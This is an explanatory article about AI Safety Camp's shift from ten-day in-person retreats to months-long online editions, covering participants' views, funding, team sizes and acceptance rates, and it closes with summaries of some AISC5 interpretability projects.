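# AI Safety Camp's move from in-person retreats to months-long online editions

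## How the camp worked in person and how it moved online

At AI Safety Camp (AISC), small teams, mostly of students and people early in their careers, try out a research project in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Volunteers started the camp in 2018 as a ten-day retreat. It has no teachers and is meant for people already convinced that the subject matters. They form a team around a question and, by working on it, find out whether they want to do this kind of research and are any good at it. The fourth edition moved online in 2020 because of COVID-19. The fifth, in 2021, was designed to run online for four months, and all but one of the editions since have used a similar format.

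Eleven editions have run so far. Most of the dates below come from the statistics that AI Safety Camp keeps on itself.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Who proposed the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Gran Canaria | Participants |
| AISC2 | 4–14 October 2018 | Near Prague | Participants |
| AISC3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | Participants |
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online (planned for Toronto) | Participants |
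| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | Participants |
| AISC6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | Mentors |
| AISC7 | 9–18 October 2022 | Near Prague | Not recorded |
| AISC8 | 4 March–18 June 2023 | Online | Research leads |
| AISC9 | 13 January–25 April 2024 | Online | Research leads |
| AISC10 | 11 January–20 April 2025 | Online | Research leads |
| AISC11 | January–April 2026 | Online | Research leads |

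### The retreats of 2018 and 2019

The camp began with Linda Linsefors, a physicist by training who wanted collaborators for AI safety research. In November 2017 she left a London conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money) with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others. Tom McGrath overheard her describing the idea and joined. Linsefors met Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of Effective Altruism Netherlands, while couchsurfing. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson joined through a Facebook group. Ellen and Linsefors tell the story in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), which is also the fullest account of how a retreat edition worked.

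The camp's design included remote work from the start. Kristoffersson's founding proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), called for about twenty researchers to choose and refine their projects online from April to July before meeting in person. The April event in Gran Canaria was meant to be a small test. But 32 people applied, too many for the twelve-person flat the organisers had arranged, so they booked a whole hostel and held the full event there, three months early.

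The organisers interviewed every applicant and asked those they accepted to write down the topics they wanted to work on. After a series of calls, five teams formed around the most popular ideas. Each team had roughly six weeks to prepare over Slack and video calls, so nobody would spend the retreat reading papers. Some teams divided up the reading, while others wrote a research proposal and sent it to senior researchers for comment.

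The retreat was mostly uninterrupted work. Teams did research for two days, presented their ideas on day four and took that afternoon off. Days five and six mixed research with support sessions, including "Hamming circles", in which a small group helps each member in turn with a pressing problem, and "research ducking", in which people explain to a partner where they are stuck. Day seven was free. Teams then did three more days of research and gave their final presentations on day ten. Two mentors who had run workshops on reasoning were there to deal with friction within teams, but found little of it. Participants organised yoga, hikes and a talk on the game-playing program AlphaZero.

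Ellen and Linsefors write openly about the parts that went badly. Participants found the support sessions useful but disliked losing daylight working hours to them. A team of five had to split because its topic was too small for five people. Applicants were unsure of their place because the organisers accepted them only on condition that they found a team. The most awkward problem was deciding when to contact advisers. Senior researchers answered email slowly, so if the organisers waited until the teams had topics, they might get no reply in time. If they wrote earlier, the researchers might turn out to know little about the topics the teams chose. Since then, the camp has changed who picks the topic and when an experienced person gets involved more often than any other part of the format, and none of those changes had much to do with being online.

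AISC2 had the same structure. Its announcement, *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, describes seven weeks of preparation in online study groups of three to five people, then ten days near Prague, with the goal of producing a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. Most of the founders were exhausted by then, and former participants ran it with the Czech effective altruism association. AISC3 followed in Madrid. Even in these retreat editions, participants were involved for about two months, mostly online. On average, they rated the research sprint higher than the online preparation at all three camps (4.5 against 3.6 at AISC1, 4.5 against 3.3 at AISC2 and 4.2 against 3.9 at AISC3).

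### Toronto, and the break at AISC4

The fourth edition was planned for Toronto in early May 2020 and was to be the first outside Europe. The call for applicants, *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020!*, went out that January. Attendance was free, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant fund, was to cover room and board.

The camp never took place in Toronto. *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* (2019), an events list that its author updated monthly, lists the in-person camp as cancelled by 18 April 2020, with the organisers "doing their best putting together a virtual camp". That left them about two weeks to prepare, or possibly somewhat more if they had cancelled earlier. The virtual camp kept the retreat's dates and ten-day length, running from 1 to 10 May in video-conference rooms after a preparation phase like the earlier ones. It used only part of the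 Toronto money, and the rest later paid for AISC5.

AISC4 was the first edition not held in person, a year before the edition that people tend to think of as the first proper online one. It moved online but kept the retreat's timetable. Because nobody had set out to design it that way, it is a poor test of what a camp planned for remote work can do. But it comes closer than any other edition to showing what happens when ten intensive days are simply moved online.

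### The four months of AISC5

AISC5 changed the timetable, running on Zoom for a little over eighteen weeks, from 23 January to 30 May 2021. Ellen organised it with Rebecca Baron, Richard Möhn, Max Chiswick and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill. Ellen and Goldowsky-Dill had worked on the improvised edition the year before. Linsefors was not involved. In a comment under an essay about the camp, she lists the editions she had co-organised by then as AISC1, AISC8 and AISC9, which matches the camp's statistics.

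The programme went through these steps:

1. Participants in different countries discussed possible projects and settled on a concrete research proposal. The topic came from the group, as it had at the retreats.
2. The new team prepared together online.
3. Members worked part-time over the following months, alongside a job or a degree.
4. At intervals the team cleared its calendar for an intensive coworking sprint, the nearest thing left to the days on Gran Canaria.
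5. All the teams met for a final online weekend and presented what they had found. Several carried on afterwards.

The best estimate of the workload comes from *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), the essay Linsefors was commenting on. Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher, wrote it after interviewing a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022. He estimates that a camp project took about a hundred hours, which works out to five or six hours a week over eighteen weeks. This is a rough figure for the programme in general, but he had not interviewed anyone from the 2022 edition, so it should fit AISC5 about as well as any edition.

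The weekly hours the organisers of AISC5 asked for, the number and dates of the sprints, what happened if a group could not agree on a proposal, and what help applicants could expect from mentors are all undocumented. The call for applications, which must have gone out in late 2020, would be the natural source for the timetable, but it is missing from the dated lists of posts on LessWrong's and EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* pages. The outline above also relies partly on a stock description. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu, 2023) introduces the camp in the same words that Ellen (who signs forum posts as Remmelt) had used for AISC5, including the part about participants deciding on a proposal. By 2023 that part no longer described how projects began, but it was still accurate in 2021. Steiner notes that projects came from the groups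 until the format changed in 2022.

In *AISC5 Retrospective* (2021), Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski report that their team spent most of the programme building its own version of a simulated environment that DeepMind had already made. They ran their first real experiment so late that they had little time to change course before the final presentations. Nobody could have attempted this at a ten-day retreat. That can count for or against the long format, since four months gave the team time for a serious piece of engineering but also let them go far with an approach they later thought they should have avoided.

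### What changed after 2021

For AISC6, in 2022, the organisers kept the months-long online format and tried to address the old problem of choosing topics by having mentors supply them. adamShimi (2021), in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!*, names John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo among the researchers who would propose and supervise open problems, and aims the camp at people who do not yet feel able to choose a problem themselves. The call also specifies an hour of work on a normal workday and seven hours on a weekend sprint day, while no surviving material from AISC5 is as explicit about time. The camp also included talks on the field and on finding jobs and funding. Steiner suspected that the organisers wanted to help people who had picked poor projects and run into trouble, but he was not sure the trade-off was a good one, since a group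 may care less about a question somebody else has set.

The camp met in person again for AISC7, held over ten days in October 2022 at Louti, the venue near Prague used for AISC2. Kristi Uustalu and Ellen ran it for about a dozen people, by invitation only. The organisers collected comments on the spot but sent out no feedback form afterwards, so there is almost no feedback from the only retreat that might have been compared with the new online editions.

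AISC8, in 2023, introduced the arrangement the camp has kept since. A research lead proposes a project, picks the team and guides the work while doing a share of it. A team coordinator, who may be the same person, looks after meetings and progress. Members had to commit at least ten hours a week for three and a half months, well above Steiner's total of a hundred hours. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp* (2023), an appeal to donors, the organisers explain that judging applications had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and that reviewers often could not tell whether someone suited a specialised project, whereas a research lead usually can. Having research leads also meant that the camp did not have to compete with other programmes for the time of well-known mentors. These reasons are mostly administrative and would apply to a retreat too, though it is hard to imagine two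 organisers housing and feeding as many people as the online camp was taking by then.

Starting with AISC9, the programme settled into a yearly schedule. *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp* (2023) describes an opening weekend in mid-January, followed by research with regular team meetings until late April. Linsefors describes the rest of the year in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024). The organisers plan in August, take applications from research leads in September, help them improve their proposals in October and open applications for team members in November. The leads choose their teams in December. *AI Safety Camp 11* (2025) announces the latest edition, a three-month online programme from January to April 2026, which follows the same calendar.

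In the 2023 appeal, the organisers wrote that with enough money they might restart the in-person camp, depending partly on an outside evaluation they had commissioned. They have not restarted it. In a later request for donations to fund a twelfth edition, they describe the programme as remote.

### What the results reports are

After each edition, the organisers usually publish a forum post collecting the teams' work. Ellen compiled the AISC5 post in June 2021, and Ellen, Linsefors and Uustalu compiled the AISC8 post in September 2023. The teams supplied nearly all of the text. Each post lists every project's members and outside collaborators, summarises the project in a few paragraphs, and links to slides and to a paper or post if one exists. One AISC8 team credits GPT-4 with most of its summary. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) still follows this format.

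Teams can be frank in these summaries, and one from AISC5 admits that it ran out of time before fitting the pieces together. But nobody checks the claims. The 2021 and 2023 posts also leave out the cost, the number of applicants, participants' ratings and who dropped out, all of which an outsider would need to judge an edition. Ellen and Linsefors disclosed much more in their account of AISC1, where they gave the total cost, named the donors, listed their mistakes and measured the camp against two goals.

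For the later editions, such figures are in the separate statistics, which also contain errors. They list twelve teams for AISC5, while Ellen's post lists six. The post is very probably right, because its six teams have 23 members, including one organiser, which leaves the same 22 participants as in the statistics.

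## The case for working online and the case for meeting in person

The camp went online because it had to, and most of the arguments about whether the move was good came later, in forum comments and fundraising appeals. The people making these arguments often had different ideas of what the camp was for.

### What a donation buys and who can take part

The organisers' main argument for working online, made in AI Safety Camp's 2023 appeal to donors, is that money a retreat would spend on "venues and plane tickets" can instead pay people to concentrate on their research. But participants are paid only if the camp raises enough. The cheapest version in the appeal covers software and two organisers' salaries, with no stipends. At that level, the saving keeps the programme running, which is a good reason to go online, but it doesn't pay participants as the organisers argue.

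They also argue that working online lets more kinds of people take part. Participants can work from home, in their own time zone, alongside a degree or a job, and the camp wants to reach people far from the field's hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. In a January 2024 comment on Holton and Yagudin's impact assessment of the camp, Linsefors wrote that established academics and software engineers were already joining, and that the part-time online format helped a lot. When Remmelt and Linsefors appealed for money again in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Linsefors added that some people cannot take the time off for a programme like MATS, which trains a small, selected group full-time under well-known researchers.

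That is a good argument against a full-time programme lasting months, but a weaker one against the camp's own retreats. Plenty of people with jobs can take ten days off, and some would find that easier than giving up ten hours a week for three and a half months. A retreat does shut out anyone who can't get a visa or leave small children for that long, but nobody seems to have counted how many applicants this affects.

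### Steiner's interviews

Outside support for remote work comes mostly from Charlie Steiner, who wanted to find out what the camp was good for. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, he writes that he interviewed "a sample" of participants and mentors, without saying how many or how he chose them. He never spoke to the organisers. Ellen later apologised for this, saying he had mistaken Steiner's request for part of a general survey of programmes, though he was also glad that the organisers' views had not influenced the essay. Steiner doesn't claim to be an expert on how people get into the field.

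Before the interviews, Steiner had thought of the camp as 35% signalling (giving people something to show employers and collaborators), 25% research output and 15% learning. Afterwards he put it at 35% testing fit, 30% signalling and 15% research output, with the rest split among other things. These figures are his impressions, not a tally of answers, but he based the change on what people told him. Everyone he asked acknowledged that the camp was fairly short and that they had been less ambitious than they might have been. They wanted to make something they could be proud of, and they often valued what they had learned about themselves. Steiner wondered whether even "testing fit" was too neat, since some people may already have decided to enter the field and only wanted an easier way in.

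The participants impressed Steiner. They knew the field and had good machine-learning skills or other useful ones. Most had spent one to three years thinking about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, usually through private study and local discussion groups, but they lacked research experience. Steiner guessed that more than 2,000 people were in this position. He based this on the number of applicants and an assumption that only 10–20% of those who wanted to try alignment research had the time and motivation to do so. He thought this left room for one more identical camp or about four somewhat different ones. The total depends on his guess of 10–20%, but if it is even roughly right, far more people were suitable than any hostel could hold.

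The interviewees placed surprisingly little value on their mentors. A few mentors spent a lot of time on their projects, but most left the decisions to the team, checked in occasionally and proofread the final report. Steiner was also surprised that the interviewees did not care about meeting in person. They tended to think they would prefer to work remotely, which is also cheaper and easier to organise, and he saw this as a strong argument for remote work.

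Steiner notes, though, that they had not tried both formats. He doesn't say which editions they attended. If most came from AISC4 and AISC5, they were endorsing the only format they knew, and people who hated the idea of months of video calls had presumably not applied.

Ellen's reply is more useful on this point than the interviews. He thought Steiner's weights matched his own impression of the first five editions, three of which were retreats. Linsefors, who came across the essay much later, wrote that it fitted her view of the camp very well. If the two organisers are right, people used the retreats and the early online editions for much the same purpose, which makes it harder to argue that the camp lost its point when it moved online. Ellen did think the list was missing the connections people made at the camp, which had mattered a great deal to some alumni's careers, but he couldn't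 work out how to weight them separately.

### Encouragement, flip charts and hugs

Gavin Leech thinks the camp lost something by moving online. He seems to have attended in 2018, and he co-founded the firm that carried out the impact assessment by Holton and Yagudin. In a comment under the assessment, he writes that what he got from the camp was probably a "hero licence", meaning social encouragement and relief from uncertainty. Some people can do the research but don't feel entitled to try, and ten days among others who take the problem seriously can change that. Leech imagines this works twenty times better in person.

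Taken literally, the figure means that an online camp would have to reach twenty times as many hesitant people to do the same amount of good. Leech doesn't present it as a measurement, and he qualifies it by guessing that perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed such encouragement. He would probably also discount the value of those who did, since independence and conviction matter so much in research. Nobody in the discussion responded to the number. Online editions can encourage some people too. Steiner found that attending had, on average, made alignment research feel more real to people and left them more convinced that they could contribute, though he warned that they were already on their way into the field. Commenting on Remmelt and Linsefors's fundraising post, a 2022 online participant using the name Laplace sees a good chance that they would never have become a safety researcher without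 the camp. This evidence doesn't show how much weaker the effect is online.

Feedback from people who went to the early retreats often matches what Leech would expect. AI Safety Camp surveyed 21 participants in AISC2, and one called the retreat among the most productive ten days of their life. One team proved a theorem, and another hugged when their program finally displayed its saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that a neural network relies on. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about the weeks of remote preparation, and two mentioned how hard it is to do maths over the internet or work over Skype.

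These respondents come closest to having tried both formats, and they clearly preferred being together. But the comparison isn't fair. They seem to have filled in the form as the retreat was ending (one was "sad to stop"), and their remote phase was a loose period of reading and planning with nobody in charge. To improve that phase, they mostly suggested regular check-ins, small compulsory deliverables and a project manager, all of which are possible online. Later editions introduced regular meetings and a team coordinator. The retreat had problems too. Asked when their returns began to diminish, some said after two to five days and others said never, while one had wanted to leave by the seventh day.

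Ellen's case for meeting in person is narrower than Leech's. In a reply under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Ellen suggests that the online edition could cater for remote teams of machine-learning engineers, while conceptual research, which works with definitions and arguments more than experiments, may go better with the chance conversations and flip-chart scribbles of a retreat. Steiner had conceded that his interviewees' indifference to meeting might be specific to machine-learning projects, but he still wanted every kind of project to try working over Discord and Google Docs.

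Ellen and Steiner give different reasons why conceptual work is hard at the camp. Steiner thinks the short, fixed timetable is the problem. Conceptual researchers flail around a lot before they make progress, so a deadline pushes teams towards projects that look more like engineering. If he is right, four months online would suit conceptual work better than ten days near Prague. One AISC2 participant said that being in the same place had been vital for getting their team to agree on what it was doing, but not for the work itself. They thought programming projects would be different. If they meant that programmers gain more from sharing a room, their view is the opposite of Ellen's guess.

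Ellen also predicted that at future retreats research output would rise to 35% of the camp's value and testing fit would fall to 15%. But at the retreat he was planning, past participants and reviewers with some experience running research would each invite independent researchers to work on a neglected area. He considered this closer to a research lab than to the usual camp. Such a group would probably produce more research than the usual camp wherever it met. The retreat became AISC7, which left too little feedback to test his prediction.

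### Mentors matter more than the venue

Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), focused mostly on issues other than whether it should meet online or in person. In the LTFF's *May 2021* grant report, he quotes his two assessments from 2019 alongside a new one. In April 2019 he had heard broadly good things from participants and liked the idea of giving Europeans a place to work on alignment. His main fear was conflict, because long in-person events are hard to run and the reviews he had read suggested that interpersonal conflict had affected many participants badly. He thought a serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do real harm.

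The AISC2 feedback describes some problems with meeting in person, most of them minor. One respondent's teammate abandoned the project but was also their roommate, so they still saw each other all the time. Another spent large parts of the retreat frustrated with somebody who was hard to work with. Ellen, imagining how a camp might go badly wrong, described an end-of-camp party with alcohol where the organisers fail to look after people and somebody crosses another person's boundaries. Working online avoids shared bedrooms and parties, an advantage the organisers hardly mention in their appeals. Online teams also fail, though less visibly. During AISC2's remote preparation, people lost interest or dropped out, leaving their teammates to carry on without them.

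By the next grant, also in 2019, Habryka's biggest concern was mentorship. He thought much of a research retreat's value depended on putting newcomers in touch with experienced researchers, and suspected a lack of mentoring explained some of the problems he saw in the camp's output. Every participant in the second camp had produced something, which he considered a very good sign. But as far as he could tell, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it, perhaps because a code repository takes so long to read. He was less certain about this grant than about any other he recommended in that round.

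In 2021 he surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had gone on to do promising work. He wrote that his worry about mentors "still seems well-placed" and that the arrangements did not appear to have improved much. He still recommended funding, and the LTFF gave $85,000 for an online and a physical camp. Some alumni reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed any substantial harm. At worst, they thought the camp had been a slightly less valuable use of their time than the alternative. He had also come to believe that newcomers wanted more events like this than existed, so the camp was not crowding out a better one. He doesn't say how many people answered the survey, and seeking out successful alumni was bound to make the camp look better. Still, asking past participants is a reasonable way to check for harm, and his reasons for funding the camp apply equally to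 a retreat and an online edition.

Habryka and Steiner therefore agree that mentors contributed little but disagree about how much that matters. Steiner came to think it didn't matter much because the camp did not aim to provide education from outside. Habryka thought it limited what the camp could achieve. Habryka has the better argument. Steiner's interviewees were judging mentors who mostly gave them very little time, so their answers are weak evidence of what a committed mentor would have added. Newcomers are also badly placed to notice missing advice, because they may not realize for months that they have chosen a poor approach, as one AISC5 team found.

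Going online neither caused nor solved this problem. A video call saves senior researchers a flight, but their attention is still scarce. Ellen admits that before AISC6 the organisers connected at most a few teams per camp with a fitting mentor. When mentors set the problems in 2022, about three were a little negative about the experience and three were somewhat to very positive. At least half the teams explored angles their mentors had not planned.

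The research leads introduced with AISC8 are partly a response to the same shortage. In the discussion under her post with Remmelt, Linsefors herself raises the objection that inexperienced people would now be leading other inexperienced people. She replies that writing a plan and leading one project is much easier than general mentoring, that the organisers help with the plans, and that leads have to take an active part in the work. Habryka was not persuaded. In a comment quoted in the same discussion, he says he had recommended against funding a later edition, probably the one in 2023, because almost none of the research leads or their directions excited him and the leads seemed markedly worse than in past years. He calls the edition virtual only to identify it, not as a reason against funding it.

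### Where the views part

Everyone accepts that a retreat costs more per person, but they disagree about whether each participant gets enough out of it to justify the extra cost. Leech thinks the flights could be worth paying for, but only for the minority who need encouragement, and that an online camp would be better value for everyone else.

The organisers and Leech also have different people in mind when they discuss who gets in. The organisers are thinking of people with a job or a degree to finish, while Leech is thinking of people who doubt that they belong in the field. He believes that rejection hurts those people most, and recalls that the camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018. For applicants with these doubts, the number of places may matter more than whether the camp meets in person.

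The deepest disagreement is over what the camp should produce. If Steiner is right that research is about 15% of the camp's value, a mediocre project can still be a success, including when it persuades a participant to do something else with their life. Habryka cares more about the quality of the research and whether experienced people engage with it. The organisers had hoped that the outside evaluation would compare the effects of online and in-person camps, but Holton and Yagudin based their main estimate on AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, which were all online. Leech himself warned that the estimate probably doesn't apply to the retreats.

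## What the online editions cost, how many took part and how they were chosen

The difference in cost between a retreat and an online camp depends heavily on whether anyone gets paid. The AISC1 retreat cost €11,572 in total, about $14,000 at the time, according to the account by Ellen and Linsefors. The camp accepted 25 people, but four couldn't come, so it spent roughly €550 on each of the 21 who did. The total excludes some things the organisers bought themselves, and presumably any pay, since they were volunteers. Later online budgets include salaries and sometimes stipends, and some are higher per person than this retreat's.

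### The grants from 2019 to 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to the camp are easy to mix up because the fund and the camp numbered the editions differently. The fund's *April 2019* grant report lists $25,000 for AISC3, near Madrid. Its *August 2019* report lists another $41,000 for what the applicants called the fourth camp, but this was not AISC4. Its organisers renamed it the AI Safety Research Program and ran it from October 2019 to March 2020. According to the program's *AISRP 2019* page, the twenty participants spent five days near Oxford, where ten senior researchers gave talks and feedback, then worked remotely for about three months and met again for eight days near Prague. So people close to the camp were combining months of remote work with meeting in person before COVID-19.

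In November 2019, Habryka (2019) reported a further $29,000 for the Toronto camp under the heading "#5", but AI Safety Camp presented Toronto as the successor to three European camps, which makes it AISC4. The improvised online edition used only part of this money, so it cost the fund less than $900 for each of its 32 participants.

Ellen says he ran both AISC3 and AISC4 on very little money. In 2021 the camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and $35,000 from SFP, probably Survival and Flourishing Projects, a small-grants programme. Much of the LTFF grant probably went to editions after AISC5, which ran that year, so the 2021 total is a poor measure of what AISC5 cost. The LTFF grant was for "a virtual and physical camp", and its payout date was 2 April, when AISC5 had been running for almost ten weeks, partly on money left over from Toronto.

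If AISC5 had spent all $120,000, the cost would have been about $5,200 for each of the 23 team members (22 participants and an organiser) named in its results report, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. Adding the whole Toronto grant would raise that to about $6,500. Both figures are upper limits based on the known grants, and the real cost may have been a small fraction of either. The camp's budget also didn't cover everything, as the LTFF separately gave David Reber $3,273 for a project he planned to do at the camp.

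### Salaries, stipends and beds

In the organisers' 2023 appeal to donors, the cheapest version of an online edition came to $58,000, with $56,000 for two organisers working four months and $2,000 for software. The full version came to $313,000 for a camp of about 160 people. That is just under $2,000 per person, made up of about $790 for organisers' pay, $1,160 for stipends and $13 for software, with no venue or travel costs.

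The AI Safety Research Program's grant came to $2,050 per participant for a programme with two residential stays. Other donors may have contributed, so the full cost per participant could be higher. A fully funded online camp would cost about as much per participant as this grant, and about three times as much as AISC1.

The organisers' point about the saving still holds, because a retreat with the same salaries and stipends would also have needed beds, food and perhaps flights. But most of a full online budget goes on paying people, which the camp could choose to do or not in either format. The frequent claim that the online camp is cheap is true mainly of editions where the organisers took little or no pay and many participants got no stipend.

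The camp had received money that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed the organisers froze $255,000 in case its creditors demanded it back. Linsefors and Ellen ran AISC9 as volunteers, with $99,000 for stipends and nothing for salaries. For AISC10 they raised about $103,000. They set aside up to $64,000 for stipends to research leads and to team members in low-income countries, but couldn't afford the $78,000 needed to pay the other members who wanted stipends.

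Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund from around the start of 2025, set out what each level of funding would buy:

- With $15,000, the organisers would support ten projects but not run a full programme.
- With $40,000 and about $21,000 left from earlier camps, two organisers could earn $30,500 each and run 25 projects.
- With $70,000, they could hire a third organiser and run 35 projects.
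- With $300,000, they could run 40 projects and pay stipends of $1,500 to each research lead and $1,000 to each team member who said it would help.

Going from 25 projects to 35 would therefore cost $30,000, or about $600 per additional participant if each team had five people. Expanding an online camp is cheap as long as the new participants are unpaid, whereas a retreat has to house every extra person.

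The appeal raised $45,115, just above the second level. The AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* also records $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including $110,000 in matching money. It is unclear how much of the $200,000 went to the 11th edition.

None of these budgets includes participants' unpaid time. The organisers of what became the AI Safety Research Program wrote in their August 2019 application that the main direct costs were "the opportunity costs of participants, organizers and advisors". Moving online doesn't reduce those costs. AISC11 participants were expected to work ten hours a week for three months, or about 130 hours each, which is more than Steiner estimated for earlier editions.

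### Going online did not make the camp bigger at first

| Edition | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AISC1 (2018) | Ten-day retreat | 5 teams, 21 participants |
| AISC4 (2020) | Ten days online | 32 participants |
| AISC5 (2021) | Four months online | 6 teams, 22 participants |
| AISC6 (2022) | Online, topics from mentors | About 47 participants (inferred) |
| AISC8 (2023) | Online, with research leads | 14 teams |
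| AISC9 (2024) | Online, with research leads | 26 projects, 130 participants besides the leads |
| AISC10 (2025) | Online, with research leads | 32 projects |
| AISC11 (2026) | Online, with research leads | 27 public projects |

Holton and Yagudin looked into the careers of 101 participants from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. If that was everyone, subtracting the first two editions' participants leaves about 47 for AISC6. They also give a figure of 130 for AISC9, while the organisers count 159 people in total. The other 29 may be project leads, since there were 26 projects and a few may have had more than one lead.

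The switch to video calls does not by itself explain how the camp grew. AISC5, the first edition planned for remote work, had 22 participants and five organisers. It was smaller than the hurried edition before it and about the same size as the first retreat. AISC9 had about seven times as many participants as AISC5 and was run by two people.

The number of applications to join teams barely changed, at least until AISC10. The organisers counted 229 in 2022, 219 in 2023 and 222 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of places seems to have grown from about 47 to 130, so the camp had room for a larger share of applicants.

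Linsefors attributes this to the research leads. In a comment under Holton and Yagudin's assessment, she writes that the camp has a lower bar for leads than MATS has for mentors, so it can have many more leads and run a much bigger programme. The leads can't explain all of the increase, because AISC6 had already grown without them, but since AISC8 they have taken over much of the work that used to limit the organisers.

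Leads can also take very large teams. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists 23 members for a single project on interpreting neural networks, one more than took part in all of AISC5. Working online makes this practical by removing a limit on size, but the camp only began to benefit once it had a way to set up and run more teams.

### Who got in

AISC1 accepted 25 of 32 applicants, or 78%, close to the 80% that Leech remembered for 2018. That would be a high rate for a research programme today. In the discussion of Holton and Yagudin's assessment, someone from MATS put that programme's acceptance rate at about 15%.

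But a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that the people accepted were weak. Leech thought the camp could admit so many only because the applicants of that period were so serious. Holton had a similar concern when he chose which editions to study, since applicants to the in-person camps were probably more committed than later ones. AI safety was more obscure then, and applying to an unknown camp in a place like Gran Canaria, as people did in 2018, already took some commitment. Neither Leech nor Holton had a measure of the applicants' research ability, however, which commitment doesn't guarantee.

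The later rates don't show online editions becoming steadily easier to enter:

- The AI Safety Research Program asked applicants for a research proposal and took 20 of 44, or 45%.
- AISC6 took about one in five, if the inferred 47 participants came from the 229 applications counted that year.
- AISC9 took somewhat more than half, going by 130 participants and 222 applications.

AISC9's acceptance rate is uncertain because the organisers later described AISC10's 405 applications as a rise of 65%, which implies about 245 for AISC9. Even then, AISC9 would have accepted just over half of its applicants. The fundraising appeals and Holton and Yagudin's assessment don't give applicant totals for AISC4 and AISC5, so it isn't possible to say whether the camp became more or less selective when it went online.

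The meaning of an acceptance rate also changed with AISC8, because research leads began choosing their own teams. An applicant with the right skill for a narrow project may get in ahead of someone who is stronger overall, and a lead who wants 22 helpers will be less choosy than one who wants three. Steiner formed his good impression of participants before this change, so it isn't evidence about participants in later editions.

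The organisers don't filter proposals very hard. For AISC9 they rejected a third of those that aimed to restrict AI development and a fifth of the rest. They said that, as volunteers, they had to settle for less thorough checks than they wanted. On Manifund, Linsefors explains that projects don't compete against each other, and any that meets a minimum standard gets in. The lead has to give a sensible account of how the project could help, and the organisers are strictest about possible harm. She thinks people learn more from even a mediocre project than they would alone.

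Chris Leong, who took part in AISC4 and later led a project, disagrees with part of this. He is grateful to the camp but thinks it relies too much on participants, who are often new to the field, to judge which projects are worth doing. Linsefors answers that the camp already requires each project to have a theory of impact. Leong has the better case if the aim is good research, though the low bar is easier to defend if the camp is meant to let people test their fit. Tristan Williams, another project lead, says he probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, a similar programme, and that the camp judged him mostly on his idea.

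Habryka's low opinion of the later leads is the closest thing to outside evidence that quality fell. Linsefors guesses that he may have begun to judge the projects more than the people, because the camp had started advertising projects before it had teams. She adds that he withdrew his support at about the time AI safety funding dropped sharply. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the newer projects were as good as the earlier ones.

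### Ellen's two weakest editions

When a donor on Manifund asked why other funders weren't more enthusiastic and whether the camps had been getting worse, Ellen replied that in his opinion the lowest-quality editions were AISC3 and AISC4. He was burned out during AISC3, which the team ran across rooms in a Spanish hotel, and COVID-19 forced a quick switch online for AISC4. Both had very little money, and he used them to argue that stable funding would lead to better camps.

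One of the two was a retreat and the other was online, so his ranking doesn't favour either format. Participants' ratings slightly support his view of AISC3, because its research sprint scored a little lower than those of the first two camps.

His point about money is less convincing. The LTFF's grant for AISC3 was larger than the whole cost of AISC1, which he doesn't list among the weakest editions, and AISC4 ended with money left over. Exhaustion and about two weeks' notice better explain the weak editions. Steady salaries might have prevented some of the exhaustion, but Ellen was also asking for donations when he made the argument.

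Nobody measured the quality of the participants or the editions in a consistent way before and after the move online. Holton and Yagudin's survey had 24 responses from all the camps combined, and they decided not to assess the quality of the research. Ellen's ranking therefore relies on an organiser's memory, and participants could see the same edition very differently. Leong says AISC4 was immensely valuable to him because he got to debate AI safety with a knowledgeable and talented group.

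## What the online teams produced and what their members did next

By the end of AISC5, one of its six teams had released a paper, while another could describe only its goals. All six worked on machine learning, five on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. None did the kind of conceptual research that Ellen thought would suffer most online, so this edition can't show whether he was right.

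### The projects of AISC5

Two teams tried to make neural networks easier to understand. Logan Smith and four others wanted to divide a network into clusters of neurons with separate functions, so that researchers could study each cluster on its own. They tried several measures of how closely two neurons are related, such as how often both are active at once, and planned to check whether the clusters were easier to interpret than the same number of other neurons. They ran out of time before combining the parts of the project.

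Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick worked on feature visualisation, which generates the input that most strongly activates a given neuron. The usual method works backwards from the neuron to the input, but what a game-playing agent sees next also depends on the game, and a program can't usually work backwards through the game. So the team trained a second network to imitate it. In the summary AI Safety Camp published, they report generating stretches of play that raised or lowered a chosen neuron's activity. But the images were blurry, and single neurons responded to several things.

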